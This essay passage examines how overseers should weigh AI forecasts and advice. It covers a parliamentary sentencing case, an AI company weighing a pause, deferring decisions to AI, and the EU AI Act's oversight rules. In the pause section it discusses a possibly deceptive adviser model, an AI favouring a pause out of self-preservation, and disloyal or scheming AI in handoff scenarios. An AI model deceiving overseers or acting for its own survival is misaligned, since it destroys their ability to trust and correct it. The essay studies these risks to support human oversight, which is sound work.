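Suppose a parliamentary committee asks an AI how longer sentences for burglary would change crime over the next ten years. The answer depends on how much crime there would have been without the law, which nobody will observe, and no AI forecaster has a scored record on ten-year causal questions. The committee should therefore give the AI's overall estimate little weight. If the AI forecasts an 8% fall in crime and the committee's reading of similar laws suggests 2%, a weight of 0.2 on the AI's forecast and 0.8 on the committee's gives a combined estimate of a 3.2% fall.

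The system may be much more useful on parts of the question. Vivalt's test suggests that AI can forecast the results of some trials, so the committee could ask it to forecast the results of a trial of a particular rehabilitation programme. The committee should also ask which evidence is causal, because Coeckelbergh warns that AI can make statistical knowledge the default at the expense of causal knowledge. For example, places with a lot of burglary may have long sentences because voters there demanded them.

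The committee can also create some of the missing conditions. It could ask for forecasts of burglary after one and two years, publish them, and have the law expire unless Parliament renews it. Introducing the law in randomly chosen districts would give a much better test, but burglars would then get different sentences for the same crime because of where they lived. That would be hard to defend, though it would be much easier to defend randomly choosing which districts get street lighting.

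### Advice to pause an AI programme

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note by Tom Davidson, works through a case in which almost every condition is missing. The head of a leading AI company asks an AI for advice. Her safety team has seen worrying behaviour in the company's newest model and can't rule out that it is systematically deceptive. The team wants to pause development, but two rivals are rumoured to be close behind and aren't pausing.

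No adviser, human or AI, has a scored record on such decisions. If the head of the company consults the model under suspicion, or a closely related one, whatever is wrong with that model could also distort its advice. If her safety team used the same model to analyse the anomalies, the team's agreement with the adviser adds little evidence. A wrong decision to continue might be impossible to reverse.

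It isn't clear which way the adviser would lean. The company that trained it profits from continuing. But *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* raises the point that AI systems helping to build a superintelligence are guaranteeing their own replacement, so a system that cared about its own survival might favour a pause.

The adviser's lean determines how much each answer should change an overseer's estimate. Suppose the head of the company starts with a 30% chance that the new model is dangerous. She thinks the adviser would recommend continuing in 90% of cases where the model is safe and in 80% of cases where it is dangerous. Advice to continue should lower her estimate only to 28%, but advice to pause should raise it to 46%. If the adviser leaned towards pausing, advice to continue would be more informative. If she can't tell which way it leans, neither answer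 should change her estimate much.

She can still get a lot from the adviser by asking for options and questions instead of a verdict. In Davidson's model answer, the adviser points out that she could pause for 90 days with fixed criteria for resuming, contact the rival companies directly, publish the findings, or go to the government. It asks what evidence would make her pause, and whether the board and outside auditors should be involved. It also warns that her belief that her company has a better safety culture is self-serving and hard to verify. She can judge all of this on its merits without trusting the adviser.

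When Davidson gave the case to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they mostly offered detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the woman in it was making her decision. He judged the answers himself after a couple of days' work, so this is only an informed impression.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber is more hopeful about such advice. He imagines advisers that are honest and share enough common ground for people to trust one another's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) were dangerous, these advisers would warn against it, and rival companies and governments could coordinate on the warning. This would remove one of the main obstacles to a pause, each side's fear that the other will carry on. But the plan assumes that the advisers deserve trust, which the safety team in Davidson's case can't establish.

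### Handing over the decision itself

Some writers expect people to hand whole decisions to AI rather than just consult it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses an extreme form of deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing the strategy. It argues that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive as AI improves, and that people will eventually be unable to control the systems anyway. It calls rushed deference hugely risky and says that having more time for safety work would be much better.

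Bentham's Bulldog is more enthusiastic about handing decisions to AI. They expect AI to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing quickly. But before any handover they want strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and they want it to have stable preferences, skill at philosophy, a willingness to revise its values, and enough intelligence for the decisions it would make. They accept that today's systems lack stable preferences, so even their argument doesn't support a handover now.

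Testing is the hardest problem for both proposals. A forecaster can build a record on thousands of settled questions, but Redwood Research points out that AI systems taking over from people would have to do well on work that nobody can check, at a scale that is impractical to test even once. Redwood guesses that these systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, but only if the first systems were good enough. It also mostly assumes that the systems aren't secretly working against people.

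Forethought's *Our research* summarises an argument by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that rapid AI progress will bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, and that people can't always leave these to future AI systems.

Redwood Research also describes a more modest version, in which people defer to AI on some tasks and keep others for themselves, such as strategy, until later systems are good enough. This is easier to defend because an organisation can apply the six conditions to one task at a time. It might adopt an AI's inflation forecasts and still refuse to let AI decide whether to pause.

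Keeping the final decision doesn't guarantee independence, though. *Types of Handoff to AIs* contrasts a programmer who lets Claude choose how to organise his files with a fictional company whose AI advises the leadership, works on its own network security and designs its successor. The programmer has handed over more decisions, but the company's leaders are in much more danger because, even if they still approve every plan, they are probably doomed if the AI is disloyal.

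### Citizens' aims and experts' means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that in a democracy, citizens should choose society's aims and experts should advise on the means. An economist who forecasts the effect of a tax doesn't take power from the voters, because they decide what the tax is supposed to achieve. On this view, a government may defer to an accurate AI forecaster on probabilities, but accuracy doesn't give the forecaster a right to choose the aims.

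This works well for next quarter's inflation but less well for the burglary law, because an estimate can contain choices about aims. Suppose an AI forecasts that the law will prevent 1,000 burglaries a year but lead to 60 more assaults, because it draws police away from other work. If the report combines these into one "harm" score and counts an assault as ten burglaries, the law's net effect is equal to preventing 400 burglaries. If it counts an assault as twenty burglaries, the net effect is equal to adding 200, even though the forecasts are the same.

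The choice of outcome can also hide a value judgement. If the report forecasts burglary but leaves out the prison population, it gives no weight to the harm of imprisonment. If it forecasts recorded crime, a drop from 50% to 45% in the share of victims who go to the police would look like a 10% fall in crime.

This problem grows when systems choose the questions. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future and assign the probabilities. If a ministry reads only those forecasts, the system's choice of questions determines which issues the ministry considers.

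The committee can deal with much of this by choosing the outcomes before it sees any forecasts, and by asking for a separate forecast for each one instead of a combined score. The system could still suggest outcomes the committee had missed, as long as it did so openly. In another of Davidson's examples, an aide asks which health bills a senator should prioritise if she wants to pass laws and please her voters. The model answer recommends bills on those criteria, then separately mentions that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously although it meets neither criterion.

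No procedure will completely separate aims from means, because citizens also care about the means. They might reject constant surveillance of every street even if it were the cheapest way to prevent burglary. Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values, but it accepts in its post that AI systems would face such questions along the way. One example it gives is how persuasive an AI should be allowed to be when it lobbies a government.

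Bentham's Bulldog rejects Christiano's division and wants AI to help set the aims. They compare a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already pass power to someone else. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, and it is unclear how people would remove an AI system that controlled the legal system. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that, on some plausible views, good decisions matter more than democratic input. The division is unnecessary on those views, but anyone who thinks people are entitled to a say won't accept better results as a substitute.

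### Official use and the law

Governments have begun to buy AI forecasts, but little is public about what they do with them. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government but doesn't describe the work, so readers can't tell whether a forecast changed any decision. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds have been the quickest buyers because they can act fast on a forecast that might make money. Hedge funds also find out quickly when a forecast was bad, which a ministry planning for 2036 can't do.

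The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, in its Article 14. These apply to "high-risk" systems, and their purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
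- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard its output.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and some kinds of policing, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. A system that forecasts inflation or the overall effect of a law doesn't obviously belong in either group, so an official who relies on one may have no duties under Article 14, even if the forecast affects far more people than a hiring decision does.

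The Act also spreads responsibility to providers, the companies that supply a system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. But an official can be aware of the bias and still lack both the time and the knowledge to find an error. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking.

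A sensible division of responsibility for a forecast would make the developer answer for its claims about the system's record, and the overseer for deciding that the record fits her question. She should not have to answer for bad luck. She may have done nothing wrong if she follows a well-tested forecast of 80% and the unlikely outcome occurs, though following an untested forecast may be reckless even if she succeeds. Coeckelbergh adds that people who can't explain how a system reached its output don't know why they are doing what they are doing, which makes it harder for them to act responsibly.

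### Approval by habit and loss of skill

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Officers can raise its risk score, but the Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 audit that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. That figure may reflect approval by habit, but careful officers would also leave the score unchanged about that often if it were right 95% of the time.

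A better test is whether reviewers catch errors. An organisation could plant known mistakes among the estimates, such as a misread date or a missing resignation, and remove any that reviewers missed before anyone acted on them. If a reviewer missed all 20 planted errors, she probably catches fewer than 14% of such errors, and the organisation should stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, the Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call this kind of reliance "cognitive surrender". The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes users who began by asking AI what to cook, went on to ask it about careers and money, and found the habit hard to reverse. This complicates the advice to start with low-stakes decisions, because good cooking advice can lead someone to trust the system with her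 savings even though it is no evidence that the system gives good investment advice.

People who stop practising may also lose the ability to notice errors. Much of the writing on this is argument rather than measurement, including the CFA Institute's essay for investors, *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026). Some data comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload might also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of forecasters.

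Lange's rule keeps experts alert for cases where they shouldn't defer, but if only 2% of an analyst's 500 forecasts a year call for her own judgement, she gets just ten chances a year to practise. A ministry could give her more practice by having her answer one question in ten before she sees the machine's estimate, and scoring both answers. Fifty such questions a year won't measure her skill precisely, but over several years they would reveal a large decline. They would also keep her in the habit of forming her own view.
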